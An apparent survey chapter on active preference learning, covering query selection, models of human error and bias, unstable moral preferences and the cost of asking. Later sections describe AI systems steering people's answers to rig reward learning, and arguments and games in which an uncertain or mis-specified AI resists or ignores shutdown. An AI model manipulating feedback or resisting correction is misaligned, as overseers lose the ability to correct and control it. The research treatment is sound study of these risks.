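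Active Inverse Reward Design, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, offers the designer a small set of scoring formulas and asks which is best. In ordinary inverse reward design, the designer chooses from every available formula, which reveals little beyond which one works best in the training environment, and asking again would mostly get the same answer. When the set contains only two flawed formulas, the designer has to say which of two second-rate results is better. For example, Alice might see two formulas that ignore stops and weigh price against overnight travel differently, so that one leads to the $6 overnight ticket and the other to the $8 daytime one. Enough of these choices could rank all the formulas instead of only identifying the best one.

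Mindermann and colleagues build each set one formula at a time, adding whichever formula raises the information gain most. Choosing five formulas from a pool of 100 this way takes about 500 evaluations, while checking every possible set would take about 75 million. They also work out in advance how the system would behave under each formula in the pool, so the designer doesn't have to wait for it to plan.

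A second type of query asks the designer to set a few weights while the system fixes the rest. Alice might get a slider for the overnight penalty and watch the chosen flight change as she moves it. One slider lets her compare many formulas while thinking about only one feature. The system uses information gain to decide which weight to leave free and what values to give the others. This search took a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

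Mindermann and colleagues tested both types with simulated designers. In one task, the system chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 randomly generated features. In the other, an agent moved around a 10 by 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some "hot" and to be approached, some "cold" and to be avoided. The system started with a million candidate reward functions and asked 20 questions. After each answer, it used the average of its posterior to plan in 100 new environments, and the researchers recorded its regret, the value it lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

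Small queries helped even when the system picked them at random. In a test with 10,000 candidates, they led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. The large query did better on the first question because it finds the best training behaviour immediately, but it provided little further information after that.

Choosing the small queries by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, and the gap grew over the 20 questions. By the later questions, only a few uncertainties remain, and a random question is unlikely to address one. Building sets one formula at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. With sliders, optimizing both the free weight and the fixed ones worked best, but choosing only the free weight gave much of the benefit.

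In another test, the true goal included interactions between features, such as a penalty that applies only when two features occur together, but the formulas in the questions were still simple weighted sums. The system could learn the true goal from the answers if its candidates included goals with interactions. When they did not, its posterior concentrated on wrong goals and it behaved poorly in new environments.

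Mindermann and colleagues obtained these results with an idealized, simulated designer and did not test the method on people. They generated the designer's answers from the same model of human error that the system used to interpret them, and they assumed that a larger set is no harder to judge than a small one. The method's questions are also about behaviour in the training environment, so, like ordinary inverse reward design, it cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing there.

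### Asking about situations that have not happened

One way round this limit is to invent situations to ask about. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that has a person judge simulated behaviour before the agent is deployed. ReQueST first learns a model of the environment, usually from random exploration, and uses it to simulate the results of different actions. The person labels each simulated step as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST trains an ensemble of four reward models on these labels, then generates new behaviour for the person to label.

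ReQueST uses four selection rules side by side:

- **Greatest disagreement** looks for behaviour on which the reward models differ. The measure is how far each model's predictions lie from the ensemble's average, which is algebraically the same as information gain if the four models are equally likely candidates.
- **Highest predicted reward** shows the person what the ensemble currently rates as excellent.
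- **Lowest predicted reward** shows what it rates as terrible, which supplies examples of unsafe behaviour.
- **Greatest novelty** looks for behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled.

The second rule can expose a mistake that all the reward models share, which questions chosen for disagreement would miss. It did so in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, where an agent had to reach a goal region. The reward models had learned from early demonstrations that moving up and to the right was good, and they extrapolated this past the goal into the far corner. The first high-reward queries were in that corner, and the error went away after the simulated user labelled them neutral. The same rule might have exposed the language models' tendency to write lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues found.

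The navigation task also contained a trap. The agent started far from it in training and near it in the test. Two comparison methods drew their questions only from behaviour the agent had produced in the training environment, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position without sending the agent to any of them, and its agent never fell in.

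That test was designed to favour invented situations, and the simulator was written by hand. A comparison with random queries from the same simulator is a better test of the selection rules. The four rules together did much better than random queries in a car-racing game, but in navigation and handwritten-digit classification they only learned faster. Much of the benefit in those two tasks therefore came simply from being able to ask about unfamiliar situations. When the researchers tested the same two tasks in the training situations, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. In car racing, where the training and test situations did not differ, it still beat those methods, mostly because the other methods' questions were less varied and seldom covered unsafe driving.

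Invented situations can also be too strange to judge. ReQueST has a setting that trades how informative a scenario is against how realistic it is, and no single value suited every task. In the racing game, the least constrained scenarios were hard to interpret, and the most realistic setting worked best. In navigation, the queries would never have covered the trap unless the system could place the agent in positions it could not have reached from its training start. All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results do not show how well people judge invented behaviour.

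### Questions in plain language

Language models made it possible to ask about edge cases in words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested an early example, generative active task elicitation (GATE), with the GPT-4 of that year. The model interviewed a person for up to five minutes and then predicted the person's judgements on cases the interview had not covered. It could invent an example for the person to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why.

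The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a piece of software should accept. The email task is a typical programming problem, with many edge cases about length and special characters that are easy to overlook. The researchers compared the interviews with short instructions that people wrote themselves and, for articles, with labels on existing examples. The interviews often led to better predictions for no more effort, and participants said the interviews brought up considerations they had not thought of.

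GATE prompts the model for a question that is informative and easy to answer, and the model uses its general knowledge to choose one. There is no explicit set of candidate goals and no calculated score. This makes it hard to explain why the model asked one question and not another, but it also allows questions about things that no candidate goal covers. An open question, such as whether anything else would make Alice turn down a flight, could reveal her objection to the airport.

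To choose existing articles for people to label, Li and colleagues used a method that spreads questions over different topics. In exploratory runs with a language model in place of the person, they found no significant difference between this method, choosing by uncertainty, and choosing at random.

### Which differences are worth asking about

Information gain gives every bit about the goal equal value, whether or not it affects what the system does. Suppose the assistant thinks Alice's overnight penalty is equally likely to be any value between $0 and $50, and that she answers without error. The highest-scoring question is whether she would pay $25 to avoid an overnight flight, which splits the range in half and yields 1 bit. Asking whether she would pay $2 yields only 0.24 bits. Yet the choice between the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime one depends on whether her penalty is above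 $2, and if she says no to $25, the assistant still can't be sure which to buy.

Ellis and colleagues argue that a system should select questions by their effect on behaviour. For each possible answer to a question, their rule takes pairs of candidate goals that would remain likely and measures how similar the two goals are in practice. The system then asks the question expected to leave the most similar candidates. If two goals differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, the rule treats them as one, and the system doesn't ask a question just to tell them apart. The designer chooses the measure of similarity, such as whether two goals rank a set of outcomes in the same order. Ordinary information gain is a special case in which the measure depends only on how probable each set of weights is.

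An earlier alternative, maximum regret, selects two plausible goals for which acting on the wrong one would lose the most value, and the person compares the best behaviour under each. This method targets serious mistakes directly, but it requires working out the best behaviour for any goal that comes up, which is often impractical. A related quantity, the value of information, is how much asking a question is expected to improve the final decision.

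Ellis and colleagues tested their rule in cases where the system learns a goal in one setting and uses it in another. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and an arm of a different make then used what the first had learned. In another, the system learned a standard of good writing from simulated readers who compared comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health, then applied it to a philosophy forum. Goals learned with the new rule transferred up to 85% better than those learned with information gain, partly because the researchers supplied examples from the second setting, which showed which differences would matter there. A system facing unforeseen edge cases has no such examples. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes (2026)* takes a similar approach in medicine. Clinicians compare patients' outcomes,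 and the method chooses the comparisons that should reveal most about a treatment's effect in the patients of interest, rather than about every detail of the clinicians' preferences.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people who try settings on an assistive device, such as a powered leg brace, and say which of two they prefer. The system had to learn both what each setting does to the wearer and what the wearer cares about. To predict preferences with 10% error, it needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a new rule that scores a question by how much it should clarify a group of unresolved comparisons. At two minutes a question, the new rule would save about 18 hours of testing compared with random choice.

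But information gain failed in two ways that are not visible in the average. It did worse than random questions at learning to predict the easiest comparisons, those between outcomes of clearly different value. When the outcomes had the largest number of dimensions, it also needed more questions than random choice did. Park and Collins think it favored remote regions where the candidate goals disagree only because they extrapolate differently, and so sacrificed broad coverage. The system also had to guess what outcome a setting would produce before it could score a question about it, which may explain part of the problem. Errors on easy comparisons are serious because the wrong option is much worse than the right one. Any selection rule therefore has to beat random choice, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) applies this baseline to preference pairs for language models.

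A good selection rule can also waste questions if it starts from a misleading posterior. People demonstrating a task often attend to some aspects and neglect others. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but give little thought to how close it passes to a person. The robot may conclude that distance to people doesn't matter, and it will then use its first questions to undo that belief. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) resets the beliefs before any questions are asked. The method keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, erases what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the weight of features that a language model classifies as irrelevant close to zero. Ordinary information gain then selects questions about the neglected features, because those are the uncertain ones.

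In simulation, this method's results were 13.0% better than those of standard information gain after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. The method depends on correctly identifying what the teacher neglected. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and needed more questions to recover it.

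Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants, where the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, both the reset and the explanation improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier with the explanation, but one was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others. The simulations showed a related problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first but made results worse as the questions went on. A person who looks only at the distance to people can teach the robot to keep away from them, but not how far out of its way to go.

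## What the human's answer does and where it misleads

When Alice answers a question, her assistant has to decide how much weight to give the answer, because she may misread a departure time, click the wrong button, or not yet know what she wants. The assistant's assumptions about such errors determine how much each answer changes its probabilities.

### From an answer to new odds

In the standard model of human choice, people make large mistakes less often than small ones. When a person chooses between *x* and *y*,

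P(picks *x*) = exp(β · R(*x*)) / [exp(β · R(*x*)) + exp(β · R(*y*))]

Here R(*x*) is the value of *x* under the person's goal, and β measures the person's reliability, as in inverse reward design it measured the designer's skill.

A simpler version ignores the size of the mistake. Suppose Alice answers correctly 90% of the time, and the assistant starts with even odds between Goal A, which ignores departure times, and Goal B, which adds $3 for an overnight flight. She picks the $8 daytime flight over the $6 overnight one. That answer has a 90% chance under Goal B and a 10% chance under Goal A. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these chances, giving 9 to 1 in favour of Goal B. A second answer supporting Goal B would make the odds 81 to 1, while one supporting Goal A would instead return them to even. This assumes that her errors are independent, but if she misread the timetable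 the first time, she may misread it again.

Because she can answer wrongly, the question is also less informative. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her reply would remain even if the assistant knew her goal, so the question yields about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

### When people err more than the system assumes

The table shows how one answer about these flights shifts even odds under three assumed values of β. A flight's value is minus its total cost in dollars.

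| Assumed β | Odds after Alice picks the daytime flight | Odds after she picks the overnight flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 1 for Goal B | 1.3 to 1 for Goal A |
| 1 | 6 to 1 for Goal B | 3 to 1 for Goal A |
| 5 | 22,000 to 1 for Goal B | 150 to 1 for Goal A |

If Alice holds Goal B and her true β is 1, she will pick the overnight flight by mistake 27% of the time. After one such mistake, an assistant that assumes a β of 5 will become more than 99% sure of Goal A and may not ask again. An assistant that assumes 0.2 will barely react to the mistake but will need many more questions to learn her goal.

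Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the asymmetry is general. If a person never errs, the true goal stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability the system assigns to that answer under the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend assuming a lower β when its true value is uncertain.

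Measuring β is better still. Ghosal and colleagues gave people known goals to act on, estimated β from the results, and used that estimate to learn other goals. In simulated grid worlds, this worked about as well as knowing the true β and, when people were very unreliable, much better than assuming β = 1. The estimate also affected which kind of feedback to request, because demonstrations were more informative than comparisons from reliable people but less informative from unreliable ones. In a study with seven volunteers, who had to give demonstrations through slippery controls, measuring β helped most when the system could choose the kind of feedback. The procedure requires people to act convincingly on a goal that isn't theirs, which may be difficult outside a laboratory.

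A wrong β does less harm when the system can adjust the scale of its candidate goals. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a demonstrator who is less reliable than the system assumes looks like one whose preferences are all weaker in the same proportion. The system can still recover the right trade-offs between price, stops and night flights. But the same paper shows that if the demonstrator is mistaken about the task's objective, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

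### Errors that point the same way

Suppose the booking page prints the cheapest fare in large green type. Alice holds Goal B, but she clicks the green fare in seven comparisons out of ten. An assistant that assumes 90% accuracy and independent errors counts seven answers for Goal A and three for Goal B. The four extra answers for Goal A shift the odds from even to 6,561 (9⁴) to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. Ten more questions of the same kind would make the assistant even more confident in Goal A.

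In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a person's systematic errors misled the robot far more when it treated them as random slips than when it knew their type. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead to notice. A robot that assumes random slips concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one.

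Lowering β helps with some biases. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted, or who judged an experience by its most intense moment. It didn't help with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for individual answers. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced a particular answer, and the method sets

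β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *D*)))

where *t* is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and *k* controls how sharply it falls. The estimate concerns the answer a person chose, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps full weight. Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke known biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Language models trained with the method preferred biased answers significantly less often. The researchers did need some examples with known correct answers to tune it, and for many questions about values there is no answer key.

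Researchers still disagree about how accurate the model of human error has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies mild assumptions under which the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. This result is encouraging when the human model is slightly inaccurate, but it doesn't help an assistant that has misunderstood seven answers in ten.

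Active learning can also bring out biases that would otherwise cancel. Suppose a language model judges answers in place of people, and it overrates long answers about programming but underrates long answers about history. Across an even mix of topics it shows no overall preference for length, but if the selection rule selects mostly programming questions, the reward model will learn to favour long answers. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, address this by choosing comparisons that help distinguish human preferences from the judge's bias. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, their method reduced regret by 29.1% relative to a similar method that ignored the overlap between the two when choosing comparisons.

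### When the preferences themselves move

So far Alice has had a fixed goal that she sometimes reported badly, but moral judgements may not work this way. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues identify three assumptions behind active learning that moral judgements can violate: preferences are stable, the system's family of candidate goals suits them, and answers contain limited noise.

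Their main evidence against stability comes from an earlier study of kidney allocation. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons each. Many changed how much weight they gave to the patients' features from one session to the next. Six comparisons appeared in every session, and for some of these, participants departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time. Their answers varied more on the choices they found difficult.

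The candidate goals are often weighted sums of such features. But a person might care about a patient's number of dependants mainly when the patient is young, which no fixed weight on dependants can express.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who broke each assumption in turn and asked them up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with two active methods: selecting the pair closest to the current dividing line between the two answers, and a Bayesian method that uses information gain. They measured accuracy on 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over 50 simulated people.

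To test the effect of unstable preferences, the researchers changed each person's preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people's preferences narrowed to one feature, some expanded from one feature to many, and some switched to unrelated weights. Before the change, both active methods did better than random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method often regained its lead within 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen each question based on earlier answers, which no longer matched the person's preferences.

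All three methods lost accuracy when the simulated people used if-then rules, combinations of features, or information hidden from the system. Active learning's advantage shrank as the mismatch grew, and with if-then rules and few features it disappeared or reversed.

The effect of noise depended on its source. In one test, people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the totals. The Bayesian method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. In another test, people drew slightly different weights each time they answered, as someone torn between two principles might. Active learning then did no better than random questions at almost every noise level. The standard choice model describes the first group reasonably well, but not the second.

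Park and Collins found a similar pattern in their simulations of people adjusting an assistive device. Noisy answers increased the advantage of active questions. But a reward model limited to weighted sums never got its error on preferences down to 10%, while a more flexible model kept improving. Developers therefore have good reason to use active learning if they expect ordinary mistakes, but they should compare it with random questions first if they doubt the stability or form of people's preferences.

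Keswani and colleagues suggest giving old answers less weight and allowing features to interact, but a developer has to know which problem is present to choose the right one. Their results come entirely from simulated people, so they show how active learning can fail on moral questions but not how often it does.

### Can a system gain by steering the answers?

A system that learns its goal from people's answers might influence those answers in its own favour. It can raise its expected score by steering people towards an easy goal if it acts to score well on whatever goal it ends up with, it can affect the answers it receives, and some candidate goals are easier to score well on than others.

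*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child treats the first parent's answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child should ask the mother. Even if asking her loses the child 1 point under either career, the child gets 9 points instead of 1.

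The researchers built this example as a small grid world and trained software agents in it, which lost 0.1 points per move. When an agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her, because only a spoken answer could set its goal. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. It kept its even odds between the two careers and went straight for the money, expecting 4.9 points. Measured by the "doctor" goal that either parent would have given it, the agent scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

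Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the system's behaviour can't change, on average, which reward function it learns. In symbols, the sum

Σ P(*h* | π) · R̄(*h*)

must be the same for every policy π, where *h* is a complete history of actions and observations and R̄(*h*) is the average reward function the system would hold after it. This still leaves room for manipulation. Suppose a coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goals, so that it will be rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, but the program's task has become much easier.

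A stronger condition rules this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the goal and answers only reveal those facts. One possible reply to the whole argument is that if Alice already has a view on overnight flights, and the assistant treats her answer as evidence of that view, it has nothing to gain by steering her. An assistant that knows green type attracts clicks will expect her to click the green fare under either goal, so her click won't change the probability it assigns to each goal.

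The reply holds as long as the assistant models its own influence correctly. If the model omits the effect of green type, the assistant will count the clicks as evidence. A system that learns by trial and error could then find that green type leads to higher scores, without representing this as manipulation. The reply also assumes that Alice had a view before anyone asked, and Keswani and colleagues give reasons to doubt that for unfamiliar moral questions.

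Another remedy is to define the goal by what people would have said if the system had not intervened. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of telling the system to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the system on. The system would then gain nothing by writing its own message. But developers would have to define "asking" and "would have written" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers can instead have the system finish learning the goal before it starts to act on it, which removes the incentive to rig the process but also the chance to correct the goal later.

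### What happens when the system has finished learning?

A system that is uncertain about its goal can have a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Alice's assistant faces a similar choice when it is about to buy the $6 overnight ticket instead of the $8 daytime one. The purchase leaves her $2 better off under Goal A and $1 worse off under Goal B, so if the two goals are equally likely, buying at once gains her 50 cents on average. If Alice can veto the purchase and never errs, she will stop it only under Goal B, and the average gain rises to $1.

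Now suppose she gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. At even odds, allowing the veto is still worth 85 cents. But once the assistant's probability for Goal A exceeds about 82%, it does better by not allowing a veto. A single earlier answer in favour of Goal A would raise that probability to 90%. A veto would then only bring the odds back to even, where the overnight ticket is still the better bet.

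*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a general version of this result, that deferring is never optimal if the person is imperfectly rational and the system has no uncertainty left. *The Off-Switch Game* includes the related caveat that a robot that can learn about its goal from another source may have a reason to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, a response from MIRI, develops this into an argument that uncertainty can't make an advanced AI accept shutdown. Its premises are roughly these:

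1. The system's real target is the goal it would arrive at after seeing all the evidence it can get.
2. People's behaviour is evidence about that target. Otherwise the system would have no reason to defer to them.
3. The system can gather the evidence while it keeps running, and can then pursue the target better than people would.
4. It can foresee this now, so it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.
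5. The target differs from what people intended.

Designers can't avoid this problem by making the uncertainty impossible to resolve. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* explains that a system with nothing more to learn maximizes the average of its remaining candidate goals. That average is a single fixed goal, which can be as wrong as any other.

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and favours the uncertainty approach, debated the argument with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The article imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. The AI asks, learns that people prefer red, and has no further use for them. Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given every other goal a probability of zero.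 He added that even if the designers had excluded the true goal, an AI that pursued one only 0.1% worse would probably serve people far better than they could serve themselves. He also questioned whether the AI could just keep observing, since staying switched on might do harm.

Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. In Yudkowsky's view, every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would lead to a goal far from human values. Even an AI produced by a perfect rule wouldn't let people correct it, though they would have no need to.

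The argument depends most on the fifth premise. If the intended goal is among the candidates and the system interprets people correctly, its confidence will usually be justified, and resisting a mistaken shutdown may serve them. The danger comes when the system is wrong in a way that answers can't fix. If Alice cancels a booking because of the airport, which none of the candidate goals includes, the assistant can only treat the cancellation as a slip or attribute it to a factor they do include, such as the departure time.

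Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed games with this kind of error. The system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. It doesn't consider that possibility, so no amount of evidence can correct its beliefs when the error occurs. In half of those cases, the action it prefers loses people 50 points. This happens in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 2.5 points per game, while no game can gain people more than 2. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to do better by ignoring it.

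A learner's own choices can also hide its mistake. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a learner that chooses between two wrong models. If acting on either model produces results that seem to confirm it, the learner eventually settles on one for good. Which one depends on chance, so the learner may end up with the worse model.

As a safeguard, Carey proposes a shutdown rule that doesn't depend on what the system has learned about its goal. In the same game, people earn 0.9 points on average when the system is hard-coded to obey the shutdown instruction. This advantage disappears if the system can avoid situations where people can give the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to prevent this by ranking safety objectives above the task goal, so that the system considers the task only after meeting them.

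## What asking costs and how often an agent must ask

How often Alice's assistant should ask her about purchases depends on how much trouble each question causes and how much damage a wrong guess would do. Asking about every purchase would save her little effort, but if it never asked, it would keep booking overnight flights.

### What a question costs

The most obvious cost is the person's time. In Park and Collins's simulations of assistive devices, even the best selection rule would have occupied the wearer for almost 14 hours. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) calls this labour a significant cost of learning rewards and points out that standard reinforcement learning does not account for it.

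Waiting for an answer is also risky, since the cheap seat may sell out before Alice replies. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) notes that keeping a person on call is costly, and that a system acting much faster than people can't get answers in time. Choosing the question also takes computation, especially if a large language model has to score thousands of possibilities.

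Questions also interrupt people and tire them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested whether the number of questions is a good measure of this burden, using pairs of conversations between users and language-model agents. Excluding ties, annotators judged the questions more burdensome in the conversation that had more of them 90.8% of the time, but found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. The paper proposes a measure that also considers whether each question was worth asking and how much reading it required. When two conversations had the same number of questions, annotators found the one that scored worse on this measure more tiring 75.0% of the time. Pointless questions tired people more than long ones did. An assistant could therefore still be tiresome if its developer limits only the number of questions.

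### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant should ask a question if the expected improvement in its final decision, called the value of information, exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose Alice's assistant is choosing between the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime one, and it considers Goal A and Goal B equally likely.

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is the overnight flight, which costs $6 under Goal A and $9 under Goal B, including the $3 overnight penalty, for an average of $7.50. If it asks and Alice answers perfectly, it buys the overnight flight under Goal A for $6 and the daytime flight under Goal B for $8. The average is then $7.00, so the question is worth 50 cents.

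Now suppose Alice answers correctly 90% of the time. Half the time her answer will favour Goal B, and the assistant will buy the $8 flight. The other half, her answer will favour Goal A, and the assistant will buy the overnight flight at an expected cost of 0.9 × $6 + 0.1 × $9 = $6.30. The average cost is $7.15, so the question is worth 35 cents. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

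| Alice's accuracy | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 50 cents |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 35 cents |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 20 cents |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 5 cents |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0 |

At 60% accuracy, her answer is still slightly informative, but the overnight flight remains the better choice whatever she says. The table also shows why fatigue matters. If answering many questions reduced Alice's accuracy from 90% to 70%, each further question would be worth only a seventh as much.

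A question is worth most when the options have nearly equal expected costs, which may not be when the goals are equally likely. With perfect answers, its value peaks at 67 cents when Goal B has a probability of two thirds, because both flights then have an expected cost of $8. Information gain peaks at even odds. A question is also worth more if the assistant will use the answer more than once. If Alice will face the same choice ten times, a perfect answer at even odds is worth $5.

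*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applied this rule to a simulated car on a crowded highway. The car kept a posterior over its user's possible preferences about speed, lanes and following distance. At each moment it estimated the value of asking the user to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and it asked the most valuable question if its value passed a threshold. For example, if the car were stuck behind a slower one with no room to move left, an aggressive driver would overtake on the right and a cautious one would slow down, so the car would have good reason to ask.

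Myers and colleagues compared the rule with two others in a study of 22 people, who each answered questions during five drives per method. Under one alternative, the car asked at random times, and under the other, it asked when it was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

| Average result | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
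| Immediate repeats of the same question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap between actual and preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The uncertainty rule mostly repeated questions, while the value rule matched people's preferred speeds more closely with fewer questions. People also rated the value rule higher on four other measures, such as how well the car drove, but those differences were not statistically significant.

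Myers and colleagues chose the threshold to produce a suitable number of questions, so it isn't based on a measurement of how much questions disrupt a driver. They also assumed people answer instantly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in city traffic. They suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead, so people have time to respond.

### Why the next question can look worthless

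An assistant that judges each question separately may ask too few. Suppose Alice's assistant gives Goal B a 10% chance, and her answers are 90% reliable. If she answers in favour of Goal B, its probability rises to 50%, but the overnight flight is still the better choice. No single answer can change the purchase, so the next question appears to be worth nothing.

But her first answer has an 18% chance of favouring Goal B, and a second question would then be worth 35 cents. Being able to ask both questions is therefore worth about 6 cents on one purchase, or 63 cents if she makes the same choice ten times. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will never ask the first question.

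Krueger and colleagues studied a general version of this problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it sees the reward for a choice only if it asks. Its score is the total of all rewards, seen or unseen, minus a fixed penalty for each request.

When each question carries a fixed charge, the best plan is to ask for some number of rounds and then never again. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile next round, because the learner will know nothing more and will have one round fewer to use the answer. So the learner has a good reason to stop asking while it is still uncertain. If a perfect answer from Alice saves 50 cents a trip and asking causes her $3 worth of trouble, the assistant should ask if she has ten trips left but not if she has five.

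A short-sighted learner stops too soon, because one more observation seldom changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues proposed estimating *m*, the number of observations in a row that it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. If *c* is the charge, the learner pays when

*c* · *m* < α · (expected loss from settling on the current favourite now)

where α is an adjustable constant. In simulations lasting 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across different charges. Schulze and Evans instead treat what the learner knows as part of the situation it plans for, so a search through possible futures can value a whole series of observations.

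The conclusion that stopping is final depends on the options staying the same. An assistant that has rightly stopped asking about overnight flights may later find a new kind of ticket, and it must then recalculate the value of asking.

Some information isn't worth asking for because it can't improve an agent's decisions. Every chess game starts from the same board, so knowing how good that board is can't improve a player's moves. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a simulated corridor forked only near its end. Methods that estimated the value of observing each position did well there because they didn't observe positions the agent had to pass through anyway. In a different corridor, the same methods earned more reward than other methods but made so many observations that they did worse overall after the penalty for each observation was subtracted.

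### How many questions are enough

Calculating the value of information requires trustworthy probabilities for the candidate goals. Another line of theory avoids this requirement by bounding the number of questions a learner could need in the worst case. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the strictest version, the KWIK learning that Taylor and colleagues discussed.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner must either make a prediction accurate to within ε or say "I don't know" and then observe the answer. One inaccurate prediction fails the run, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also stay below a limit set in advance.

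If the list of hypotheses is finite and the answers contain no errors, the learner only has to output "I don't know" when the remaining hypotheses disagree. Each answer then rules out at least one of them, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses does this at most N − 1 times.

Li and colleagues describe a bar with one troublemaker, who starts a fight whenever he is there unless the one peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups of customers but only 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that memorized the result for every group might output "I don't know" 1,024 times, while one that eliminated pairs would do so at most 89 times.

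This limit is much higher than the one for a learner that can choose its own questions. With a million candidate goals, 20 perfectly chosen questions might be enough to identify the right one. If an adversary chose the cases instead, it could make each case eliminate only one candidate and force the learner to admit ignorance up to 999,999 times.

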